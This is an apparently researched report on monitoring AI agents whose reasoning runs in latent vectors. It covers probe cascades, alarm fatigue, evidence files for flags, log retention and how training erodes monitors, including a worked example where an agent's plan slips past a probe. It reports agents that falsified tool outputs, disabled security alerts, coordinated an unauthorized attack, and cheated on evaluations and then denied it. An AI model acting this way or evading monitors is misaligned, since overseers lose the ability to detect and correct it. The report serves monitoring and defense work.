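The reader reduces an impossible workload to one that a few people could manage. But each stage can miss harmful cases and can't recover those missed earlier, so the developer has to report the recall of the whole cascade in the safety case. The developer also has to measure each stage on the cases that reach it. The harmless trajectories that a probe wrongly flags are probably harder to clear than average, and a reader that clears 99% of ordinary traffic might clear only 90% of these. That would leave 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

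A cascade also saves a lot of compute. In the example, the reader examines only one trajectory in 1,000. If the probe uses a ten-thousandth as much compute per trajectory as the reader, the two together use about 0.11% as much as the reader would use to check every trajectory.

The amount of compute saved varies across published tests. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that putting a probe in front of a language model typically gave equivalent performance with a half to a third of the compute. The combination also beat either method alone, except when the language model was Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute of those tested. Kramár and colleagues cite a more favorable result by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, whose 2025 cascade kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the probe.

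These results may not carry over to harmful intent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published cascades that start with probes, but as *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) points out, both are meant to detect misuse by users, not misaligned models. Both also rely on text in the second stage, which for continuous thoughts would have to be something like a verbalizer, and that would change the costs.

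If the probe flags 0.1% of trajectories and a verbalizer as large as the model describes every thought in them, using about 500 tokens each, it generates an average of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 tokens per thought the model computes, an overhead of roughly 50%. Describing only the highest-scoring tenth of these thoughts would reduce the overhead to 5%, which is practical.

Checking what the probe missed takes much more computing power. Describing every thought in a random 5% of the activity it cleared, the share OpenAI samples, would take about 25 times as much computing power as the monitored model uses.

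Random review can reveal that a probe is failing badly, but it can't confirm that one is excellent. In the example, the probe misses one harmful trajectory every ten days, so a 5% sample would contain a missed case about once every 200 days. If the probe's recall were only 50%, the sample would contain one every four days. Random review also adds false alarms. If the reader wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 500,000 trajectories sampled each day, that would add 500 false alarms a day, five times as many as came through the probe.

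### What developers disclose

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehavior at rates that would produce about 6,300 flags per 10 million trajectories for GPT-6 Astra and 13,500 for GPT-5.6 Sol, if each model ran that many a day. Some of the flags were presumably correct, so these aren't false-positive rates, but reviewers would have to handle correct and false flags alike. Alarms at the highest severity are much rarer. Five months of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents produced none from real conversations. Reviewers could easily handle that volume, but it leaves no real cases for measuring recall at that level.

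According to its October description of the system, OpenAI can't keep alerts active around the clock for every workload because there are too many false positives. Only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. OpenAI limits alerts from other traffic to office hours and switches them off for internal Codex traffic.

This weakens the reassurance from the replay of the Hugging Face incident, in which the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. Those agents were running evaluations, not training. A similar alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours if nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is developing an automatic stop for unanswered alerts, which would keep agents from running through such a delay, but each unanswered false alarm would also stop somebody's work.

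Figures for compute overhead are easier to find than figures for staffing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported an August estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to compute use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, but 20% on top of the original work is a sixth of the total. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. In September the company extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

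Using a cheaper reviewer model can lower recall. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, though part of the difference arose because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Anthropic reviews transcripts after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

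Anthropic also reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. That traffic included the incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Even a perfect monitor has an effective recall of 0.2% on traffic sampled at that rate. If 100 harmful trajectories had occurred there, the chance that the sample included at least one would have been 18%. Sampling can reasonably estimate how common a behavior is, but it can't support a claim that monitoring will catch a particular harmful act.

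### Tired reviewers and wrongful stops

When only one flag in 1,000 is real, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. Reviewers in this position will probably start to skim, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a safety case, the reviewers are another stage of the cascade, with their own recall. If they wrongly dismiss 20% of the true flags they receive, the two-stage cascade's 94% recall falls to 75%. The developer can measure the reviewers' recall by slipping known harmful cases into the queue.

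People may also switch off alarms that bother them, or an agent may do it for them. OpenAI disclosed that one agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications.

Automatic stops avoid the tired reviewer but interrupt legitimate work. Let p be the precision, H the harm that a correct stop prevents and C the cost of a wrongful one. Stopping on every flag is worthwhile if

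p × H > (1 − p) × C.

With the probe alone, stopping is justified only if the harm would be at least about 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Once the reader has checked the flag, 11 times as bad is enough. Stealing a company's customer records is easily 1,000 times worse than a half-hour delay, so the rule can favor stopping even when almost every flag is false. But a wrongful stop could also do serious damage if it pauses an agent halfway through a database migration or an emergency security patch, so the monitor should block only the next risky action where it can and let the rest of the task run.

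Wrongful stops also affect some users more than others. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would have one about every 50 days, which is tolerable. But the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of short, harmless prompts about security, and at that rate a security professional with the same workload would have more than one a day. Google's cascade would clear some of these. Without a good second stage, though, the people most affected would be those who defend systems against attack, and they would have good reason to move to a less closely monitored model.

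Since each user sees few flags, a developer can also spread the work by asking users to review their own. OpenAI does something similar in its external monitoring. The system doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, but where automatic intervention is possible, it can pause a conversation and show the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. User review works fairly well for misaligned behavior because users know what they asked for and allowed. It fails when the user is causing harm or has left the agent running overnight. With a latent-thought monitor, users might see only a score, and would probably learn to click "continue" without investigating.

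## Turning a flag into evidence people can check

When a CoT monitor flags a task, a reviewer can read the sentence that triggered the flag and the text around it, then decide whether the monitor was right. A probe's flag comes with only a score, which isn't enough for the reviewer to judge whether the probe was right.

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove accounts that nobody has used for a year from its file access rules. While doing this, the agent adds its own account to the group that runs backups, whose members can read every customer's records. It might need that access to find out which accounts the backups depend on, or it might be giving itself access to data it isn't allowed to see. A remark in its chain of thought that the auditors never check the backup group would be almost conclusive evidence for the second explanation. A probe score of 0.97 is consistent with both, because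 the probe may be responding to the subject of permissions.

A chain of thought doesn't always contain such a remark either. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and some wrote almost nothing for the step where they cheated.

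### A case file for one flag

To judge the probe's flag, the reviewer needs a file that connects the score to things people can check. With invented numbers, the file for this agent might contain:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Score and calibration | 0.97. Of 400 earlier flags with similar scores on similar tasks, 4 were harmful |
| Step where the score rose | Below 0.1 until thought 412 and above 0.9 afterward. The agent had just read a list of the groups that auditors check |
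| Descriptions | Two verbalizers both mention keeping a change away from auditors |
| Similar past cases | Of the 20 closest, 17 were harmless backup changes and 3 were thefts planted in tests |
| Actions that followed | The agent opened customer records that its task didn't require |
| Reruns | 80 of 100 unaltered copies made the same edit, compared with 12 of 100 with the suspect feature removed |

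About 1% of earlier flags like this one were real. That record is more useful than the score, which can't be read as a 97% chance of harmful intent because harm is far rarer in real traffic than in most test sets. The 1% figure is too low if reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the earlier flags, and it may not apply if those flags came from a different version of the model.

The step where the score jumps shows the reviewer where to look, but an innocent agent that read a list of audited groups would probably represent auditing too. The developer can test for this by inserting the same list into harmless tasks and checking whether the score also jumps there. There may also be no single such step, since Macar and colleagues found that a hint can influence a model gradually.

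People can read the verbalizers' descriptions, but these often contain made-up details. A second verbalizer protects only against mistakes that the first doesn't share. If both started as copies of the same model and were trained on the same summaries, they may well produce the same false motive. The developer should therefore run both on harmless edits to access rules and count how often their descriptions mention hiding from auditors.

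A description is most useful when it leads to evidence that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The Decoder reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and that the descriptions suggested the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers guessed that the training data paired English prompts with answers in other languages, and later confirmed that such data existed. In the access-rules case, a reviewer could follow up on the description by checking whether auditors ignore the backup group.

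**Past cases** show how similar situations turned out. But the known harmful cases are those that somebody planted or caught, so a new kind of theft may have no close match. The vectors may also be similar only because the tasks all involve backups. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on hand-identified examples to estimate how much it missed, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

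The agent's actions are the easiest evidence for an outsider to check, although an innocent agent might also open a few records to test the new rule. The log of those actions should come from the storage system rather than the agent's transcript. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face incident, reports that agents had falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Asking the agent what it did is also unreliable. Help Net Security reports that models in UK AISI's tests admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time when asked.

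**The reruns** test whether the feature that the probe detects contributed to the edit. The developer restores the agent to a point just before thought 412 in a sandbox and removes the probe's direction from every later thought:

z′ = z − (w · z / ‖w‖²) w

Here z is the thought, w is the probe's list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. In the earlier probe example, z = (2, 1, 0.5) and w = (1, −0.5, 2), so w · z = 2.5 and ‖w‖² = 5.25. The altered thought is about (1.52, 1.24, −0.45), and its score falls from 0.82 to 0.27. Every altered thought scores 0.27, so the drop in score proves nothing, and the evidence is instead the change in behavior, from 80 edits in 100 runs to 12.

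The developer also has to remove a random direction of the same size, because any damage to the thoughts might stop the edit. If 78 of 100 copies still make the edit after this random removal, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The feature could still be something innocent, such as the ability to work with permissions at all. The developer can test for this by removing the feature from agents that have legitimate edits to make and checking whether those edits disappear too. If the suspicious edit continues after the feature is removed, that doesn't clear the agent, since the model may represent its plan in more than one way.

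Another kind of rerun doesn't require interpreting vectors. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real target during a test, UK AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Missing information about the target therefore doesn't explain the attacks. An agent that reasons in continuous thoughts still reads its files as text, so the developer could change the list to show that auditors do check the backup group. If the number of copies that make the edit falls from 80 to 15, the reviewer has good evidence that the agent was avoiding the auditors.

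### How the evidence adds up

Each item should change the reviewer's estimate according to how much more common it is in harmful cases than in harmless ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of harmful cases with this evidence / share of harmless cases with it)

The file starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. With invented shares for the other items, the estimate changes as follows:

| Evidence added | Harmful cases with it | Harmless cases with it | Estimate afterward |
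|---|---|---|---|
| One verbalizer mentions avoiding auditors | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| The second verbalizer agrees with the first | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| The agent opens records it doesn't need | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| The edit mostly disappears in the rerun | 70% | 14% | 97% |

The second verbalizer adds little evidence because it repeats the first one's mistake in 40% of the harmless cases that the first wrongly flagged. A reviewer who treated the two as independent would multiply the odds by 12 twice and reach a probability of 59% instead of 20%. If someone had stopped the agent before it opened any records, the remaining evidence would give a probability of only 55%.

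The developer has to measure these shares on cases with known answers, but labels for continuous thoughts are hard to get. Until the developer does, a reviewer can't know how much weight to give two matching descriptions, however convincing they sound.

### More accurate or only more confident

A case file might make reviewers more likely to believe a flag without making them more accurate. Suppose reviewers see 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, all flagged. With only the score and the actions, they uphold 70 of the flags on harmful cases and 30 of those on harmless cases. With the descriptions added, they uphold 90 and 50. They judge 140 of the 200 cases correctly both times, because the 20 additional harmful cases they catch are offset by 20 additional false alarms they uphold.

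A model's stated reasoning seems able to mislead AI reviewers. In the UK AISI test that Exame reported, an AI monitor missed far more violations when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. When METR used AI agents to analyze the Hugging Face transcripts, its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Neither result measures human reviewers, but people can also be fooled by a fluent excuse. If the model had represented such an excuse in its latent states, a verbalizer could repeat it in its description.

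A developer can test its reviewers with cases whose answers it knows. The reviewers would give a verdict and a confidence level after seeing the actions, then again after reading the rest of the file. In some files, the developer would replace the descriptions with ones from a different case on the same topic. If reviewers uphold those flags as often as flags with the original descriptions, the content of the descriptions isn't helping them.

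### How much proof each response needs

Under the earlier rule for automatic stops, a 1% chance of a flag being real is more than enough to justify a half-hour pause, but often not enough to justify withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

| Response | Cost if the flag was wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the task or block the edit | A short delay | The score |
| Undo the edit and limit the agent's permissions | One customer's work is disrupted | The score, the descriptions and a log of the actions |
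| Take every copy of the model off similar tasks | Many customers lose a service | The whole file and a decision by a person |
| Withdraw the model | Every user loses it | Reruns that a second team has reproduced, and preferably more than one case |
| Report deliberate wrongdoing to a regulator | Officials may act on a false finding | Records that outsiders can examine for themselves |

These standards also fit the time available. The score is available immediately and the descriptions soon after, so staff could use both within OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false positive. Hundreds of reruns and an independent check would take longer, but the agent can stay paused until they finish.

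The table is a poor guide when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because even a 20% chance that a model is trying to cause one could justify withdrawing it. *Safety Cases* describes a strict response policy under which the developer withdraws a model after a single clear and competent attempt. In the access-rules example, a score alone isn't enough to establish a clear attempt. The developer should therefore decide in advance what evidence in a case file would be enough, because the pressure to keep a valuable model running will be strongest after the flag.

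Reporting an incident to a regulator requires less proof than explaining why it happened. The storage log would be enough to report that an agent had opened customer records without permission. Reporting such incidents is still voluntary in the United States, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express.

The people who decide on the most disruptive responses are rarely interpretability researchers. Taylor reports that UK AISI, drawing on interviews with experts, described chain-of-thought reasoning as "among the most compelling sources of evidence" for persuading decision-makers to act. An executive or official can understand an incriminating sentence by reading it, but to accept evidence from rerunning the model without a particular feature, they have to trust the team that chose the feature, removed it and interpreted the result.

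### What the Hugging Face investigators could read

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much chains of thought can help explain an incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another had shared an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR lists the main data sources as more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

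| Question | Evidence from actions and messages | Evidence from the chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents know the attack was off limits? | They attacked systems outside their task | Many acknowledged that it was out of scope |
| Why did they join? | They searched for data about their test | Of 100 that joined at the peak, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help other agents |
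| Whom did they want to deceive? | They falsified some records | Mostly the automated scorer and security checks, and only rarely people |
| Did any think of warning a person? | None did so | Between three and six considered it |

The last row would be the hardest to recover from latent states. An agent that thinks of reporting an attack and drops the idea takes no action that investigators could find later. To conclude from latent states that hardly any agents had this thought, investigators would need a monitor that rarely misses it. Verbalizers leave out too much to meet that requirement.

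The message board might still have existed if the agents had reasoned in continuous thoughts, as long as they still wrote to one another in words. The investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But the messages were abbreviated and hard to understand on their own, so METR used the surrounding transcripts, including the reasoning, to work out what they meant.

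Even with all that text, the investigation was difficult. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the AI-written analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He says the incident was easier to understand partly because the models reasoned in natural language, and warns that future models may reason mostly in activations.

Text also let people catch some of the AI analysts' mistakes. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious. The researchers noticed and said so in their report. If the evidence had been a series of vectors, they would have needed a second verbalizer to check the first analysis.

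Text is also easier to share than latent vectors. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw excerpts from the chains of thought, with others paraphrased, but anyone can read the raw excerpts and form an opinion. Vectors would be useless to readers without the model that produced them, and few developers would share a frontier model's weights.

### Records and exact replay

METR could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted access to it. The investigators could still read what the model had written. If the model had reasoned in vectors, they would have needed verbalizers that OpenAI had already trained on it, and they could not have rerun anything.

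Saving the vectors themselves is manageable. Each continuous thought takes about 16 KB, so a task with 10,000 of them takes about 164 MB. If all 10 million daily trajectories in the earlier example were that long, the developer would need about 1.6 petabytes of storage a day.

A developer could save space by keeping only the text and recomputing the vectors later, but small rounding differences between computers make this less reliable for continuous thoughts. When a model reasons in text, choosing a word usually removes these differences, because slightly different probabilities still lead to the same word. A continuous thought passes them on to the next thought. If a difference grew by only 1% per thought, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 thoughts. An investigator might then examine a plan the original agent never had.

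Saving vectors only for flagged tasks would leave out the cases the monitor missed. METR's first sets of transcripts had a similar gap. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned of the falsified tool outputs only after receiving a much fuller set. To check that set, they sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them.

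How long the developer keeps the records also matters. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, about two months before the attack, so a 30-day limit would have erased the early evidence. In the example, keeping everything for 90 days would take nearly 150 petabytes. A developer that can't afford that much storage could keep all the text and actions, but keep vectors only for flagged tasks, tasks with high-risk permissions and a random sample of tasks.

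An exact rerun requires more than the vectors:

- the weights of the model, the probe and the verbalizers
- the sampling settings and random seeds, which determine the words the agent picks
- the software version, type of chip and numerical precision
- every tool result, and a copy of the files and systems as the agent found them

Taylor recommends keeping logs good enough to reproduce worrying behavior, and lists logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behavior changes.

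Flags raised during training are the hardest to replay because the weights keep changing. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving all 5,000 versions from a training run would take 10 petabytes. Saving every fiftieth version would take 200 terabytes, but investigators would usually have to rerun the agent on slightly older or newer weights than the ones it had used. Before altering the saved version, they should check that it makes the flagged edit about as often as the original agent did. If it doesn't, they will learn little about the original agent by removing the suspect feature from the saved version.

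## Keeping the monitor accurate under training pressure

Training changes a model's weights, so a latent-thought monitor that was accurate on one version can fail on the next. This can happen if the developer trains the model against the monitor's score, rewards outputs in a way that also changes the reasoning, or chooses between versions by how often the monitor flags them. It can also happen if the latent states gradually change during training that doesn't involve the monitor.

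### Training against the score

Suppose the agent that repairs the sales report finishes 60% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it logs in with the administrator's password. The developer gives it a reward of 1 for a finished report and subtracts 0.5 if the monitor flags the run.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly, no flag | 0.60 |
| Logs in, and the monitor flags it | 0.40 |
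| Logs in, and the monitor misses it | 0.90 |

Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent makes many attempts, and the monitor scores the latent states in each.
2. The reward code subtracts the penalty from flagged runs.
3. The optimizer changes the weights to make the better-rewarded runs more likely.

If the monitor has 90% recall, logging in earns 0.45 on average, less than honest work, so the agent may well learn not to use the password. But it earns the most in runs where it logs in and the monitor misses it. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by representing it in a way the monitor doesn't recognize, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Training will tend to produce whichever change is easier to reach.

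Optimization pressure is any training or selection that rewards a model, on purpose or by accident, for looking harmless to the monitor. A developer can easily apply it by accident. In the earlier example, the agent decided to use the password in 30 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flagged 27 of them. If the developer discards the flagged runs and trains the next version on the other 973, only 3 harmful runs remain in the data. That is an improvement, but all 3 are of a kind that the monitor misses.

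### Rewards that spill over

Training can change a model's reasoning even if the developer keeps the monitor out of the reward and scores only the outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two causes. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely, and training then reinforces both. Together, the paper's two mitigations gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

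Korbak and colleagues describe a less direct form of training pressure. People who can see a model's reasoning while they rate its outputs may let the reasoning influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then carries the raters' preferences about reasoning into training, even if it never sees any reasoning.

Spillover may not require safety training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain of thought can stop revealing misbehavior even when it is under no optimization pressure.

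### Choosing versions by their flags

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and release one of them. Suppose they test three checkpoints on 10,000 tasks each and that, for simplicity, the monitor raises no false alarms.

| Checkpoint | Harmful runs | Monitor's recall | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 |
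| C | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the fewest flags will pick C, which misbehaves as often as A and is much harder to monitor. Selection alone is enough to cause this, even without a penalty on the monitor's score. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen across training runs. If a developer uses a monitor to find and patch the flaws that let models cheat, the cheating that the monitor misses remains in the next run.

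Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability degrades. Choosing one requires comparing the monitor's recall across checkpoints on cases with known answers, and the highest score will tend to overstate the true recall. If 20 checkpoints all have a true recall of 90% and the developer tests each on 100 different harmful cases, the best of them will score about 95% by chance. The developer therefore has to test the chosen checkpoint again on new cases.

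### Drift

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of latent states. Training may rotate the direction in which the model represents a harmful plan while the probe's weights stay the same. If that direction rotates by an angle θ, the probe's signal falls to cos θ times its original strength.

In the next table, harmful states initially score 4 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and the developer has set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. The scores follow a bell curve with the same spread throughout.

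| Rotation | Average score of harmful states | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 95% |
| 30° | 3.5 | 87% |
| 45° | 2.8 | 69% |
| 60° | 2.0 | 37% |

The false-positive rate stays at 1%, so the monitor raises false alarms on harmless traffic at the same rate as before. The developer might mistake the drop in detections for better behavior. If harmless states drift too, the false-positive rate can rise or fall.

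### Why continuous thoughts may be more exposed

An optimizer can't differentiate through a model's choice of a word, so it has to try whole chains of thought and learn from the reward for each one, usually a single number. Continuous thoughts don't have this limit. For a run with 1,000 thoughts of 8,192 numbers each, a penalty from a probe gives about 8.2 million derivatives, each showing which way to change one number to lower the probe's score.

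An example with two numbers shows how this can go wrong. The monitor reads only the first number of a thought (z₁, z₂) and flags the run if z₁ is above 1. The agent logs in if z₁ + z₂ is above 2. The optimizer minimizes

loss = (z₁ + z₂ − 3)² + z₁².

The first term stands for the task reward, which favors logging in because that helps to finish the report. The second is the penalty for a high monitor score. Starting from (2, 1), with each step moving the thought by 0.1 times the derivatives, training goes as follows:

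| Training step | z₁ (the monitor's score) | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ | Does the agent log in? | Does the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.94 | 2.60 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 0.03 | 2.96 | 2.98 | Yes | No |

The penalty pushes z₁ down, and the task reward then compensates by pushing z₂ up. The score falls almost to zero even though the agent keeps logging in throughout.

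If the login depended on z₁ alone, training could lower the score only by weakening the plan. This is another reason the safety case needs evidence for its relevance claim. But training also changes the layers that use the thought, so they may learn to rely on z₂ even if they didn't at first. A real thought also has far more room to change without affecting the score. A linear probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers measures one direction, which leaves 8,191 others free. With 100 probes, at least 8,092 are still free. Some models trained against latent monitors have learned to evade them.

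Spillover, in which a penalty on outputs also changes the model's thoughts, could be worse with continuous thoughts than with a written chain of thought, because the penalty's gradients flow back through every thought that led to the output. A developer could block these gradients at the thoughts and let only the task reward's gradients through, but the same weights usually produce both thoughts and outputs, so some spillover would remain.

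Text also starts out with the meanings that words have in human writing, which continuous thoughts lack. But the difference between text and vectors is smaller if the developer uses the monitor's score only as part of one overall reward, because the optimizer then never receives the monitor's own gradients. It's unclear how much of the difference would remain in a large model.

### What happened with text

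Training pressure can also make a written chain of thought less revealing. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought could keep misbehaving while its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI has since tried to avoid penalizing the chain of thought, so that the model has no reason to make its reasoning look good. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines hide the reasoning from automated graders and call for reducing cheating by penalizing attempts to exploit the test environment and cleaning up flawed training data.

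Developers have broken this rule by mistake. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded after an investigation that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic disclosed a similar accident in training some of its Claude models. The same kind of mistake could happen with a latent-thought monitor, for instance if its scores ended up in a log that the reward code reads.

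Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't prevent every decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability, silent reasoning and CoT controllability. Better text prediction in early training and some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

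That is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI found that models had less control over their chain of thought after more post-training. Both proxies are imperfect. In some of the November tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitoring, according to Inc. Russia.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can raise monitorability, apparently because the model's reasoning becomes narrower and more predictable. Allowing longer contexts in training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance, and very hard training tasks produced almost no gain. A developer therefore has to measure whether its monitor still works rather than infer it from the type of training.

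### Defenses and their costs

**Keeping a monitor out of training** is the most important protection against optimization pressure. Taylor recommends that developers not train on the most informative and fragile sources of evidence, and that they keep these sources independent of the ones they do train on, so that both are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. For example, a second probe trained on the same labels as the first might measure nearly the same direction and fail when the first one does.

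Holding out a monitor means the developer can't use its best detector to correct the model. It also limits how the developer can respond to what that detector finds. Suppose the held-out monitor detects a problem, and the developer keeps retraining the model until the monitor no longer does. If each attempt has a 20% chance of fixing the problem and a 5% chance of leaving it in place but hiding it from the monitor, then when the alarms stop there is a one in five chance (0.05 / 0.25) that the problem is still there. The developer should instead find and fix the cause of the alarm, then confirm the result with a monitor it hasn't used to decide when to stop retraining.

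**Using several monitors that fail differently** makes it harder for one change to defeat them all. In the two-number example, a second monitor on z₂ would have had its score rise from 1 to almost 3. The layered system that Business Today describes at OpenAI already combines monitors this way, but its reviewers rely on written reasoning. For continuous thoughts, a developer might combine a probe, a verbalizer and an action monitor. This takes more compute and usually adds false alarms. The monitors also may not fail independently, and Taylor lists finding out which monitoring methods degrade together among the research most worth doing.

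**Retraining the monitor for new checkpoints** addresses drift. The developer has to rerun the labeled tasks, because the old vectors may not represent what the new model would think, and recheck the labels, because the new model may make different decisions. With 2,000 labeled tasks and 5,000 checkpoints, that would take 10 million runs. Retraining at every fiftieth checkpoint would take 200,000 runs, but drift between those checkpoints could go unnoticed. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of optimization pressure if the developer puts each new monitor back into the reward, because training then optimizes the model against the new monitor.

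**Measuring drift** helps a developer decide when to retrain. The most direct way is to run a fixed set of known cases through each checkpoint and record the recall of both the old probe and a newly trained one.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Works | Little drift in this feature |
| Fails | Works | The representation has moved, and retraining is enough |
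| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it in its new form |

The last result should stop the developer from relying on the probe. The angle between the two probes is easier to calculate than recall but less informative, because probes that point in different directions can work equally well on the same data. Even the recall test covers only cases that somebody thought to include. The representation of a planted flaw may stay in the same place in the latent states while the representation of a real plan moves. Taylor recommends measuring whether concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether that makes good probes harder to train afterward.

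### Rewarding informative reasoning

These defenses try to preserve whatever monitorability a model happens to have. Anwar and colleagues think developers could train for it instead. Their starting point is that reading the chain of thought can't improve on reading the prompt alone unless the reasoning carries extra information about the property of interest. Even then, a real monitor may fail to use it. They prove that

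gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I),

where I is the information that the chain of thought adds to the prompt about, for example, whether a run is harmful. If I is 0.02 (in natural-log units), even a perfect monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points. Because developers don't know in advance which kinds of harm will matter, Anwar and colleagues reward information about the whole output.

The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for each one is

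[ln p(output given its own reasoning) − ln(average p(output) over all the chains)] / length of the output.

Suppose the output is a command to log in as the administrator. Its probability is 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other chains. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98, before dividing by the length. If all four chains were vague and left the probability at 0.3, the reward would be zero. The reward therefore encourages the model to write down what distinguishes one course of action from another. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to evade a particular monitor.

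A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code. In the follow-up, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, which makes it costly to give old words new meanings. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains. The results include models whose monitorability they or others had damaged on purpose:

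| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a CoT monitor | Recall on cheating | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| The same model | False-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Trained on documents about monitoring | Recall on deceptive runs | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undamaged, tested on harmful requests | Balanced accuracy of a probe | 71.4% | 80.2% |

Without the penalty, recall on cheating rose further, to 54.5%, but the false-positive rate reached 20.1%. On a third damaged model, trained to write shorter reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on one test and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

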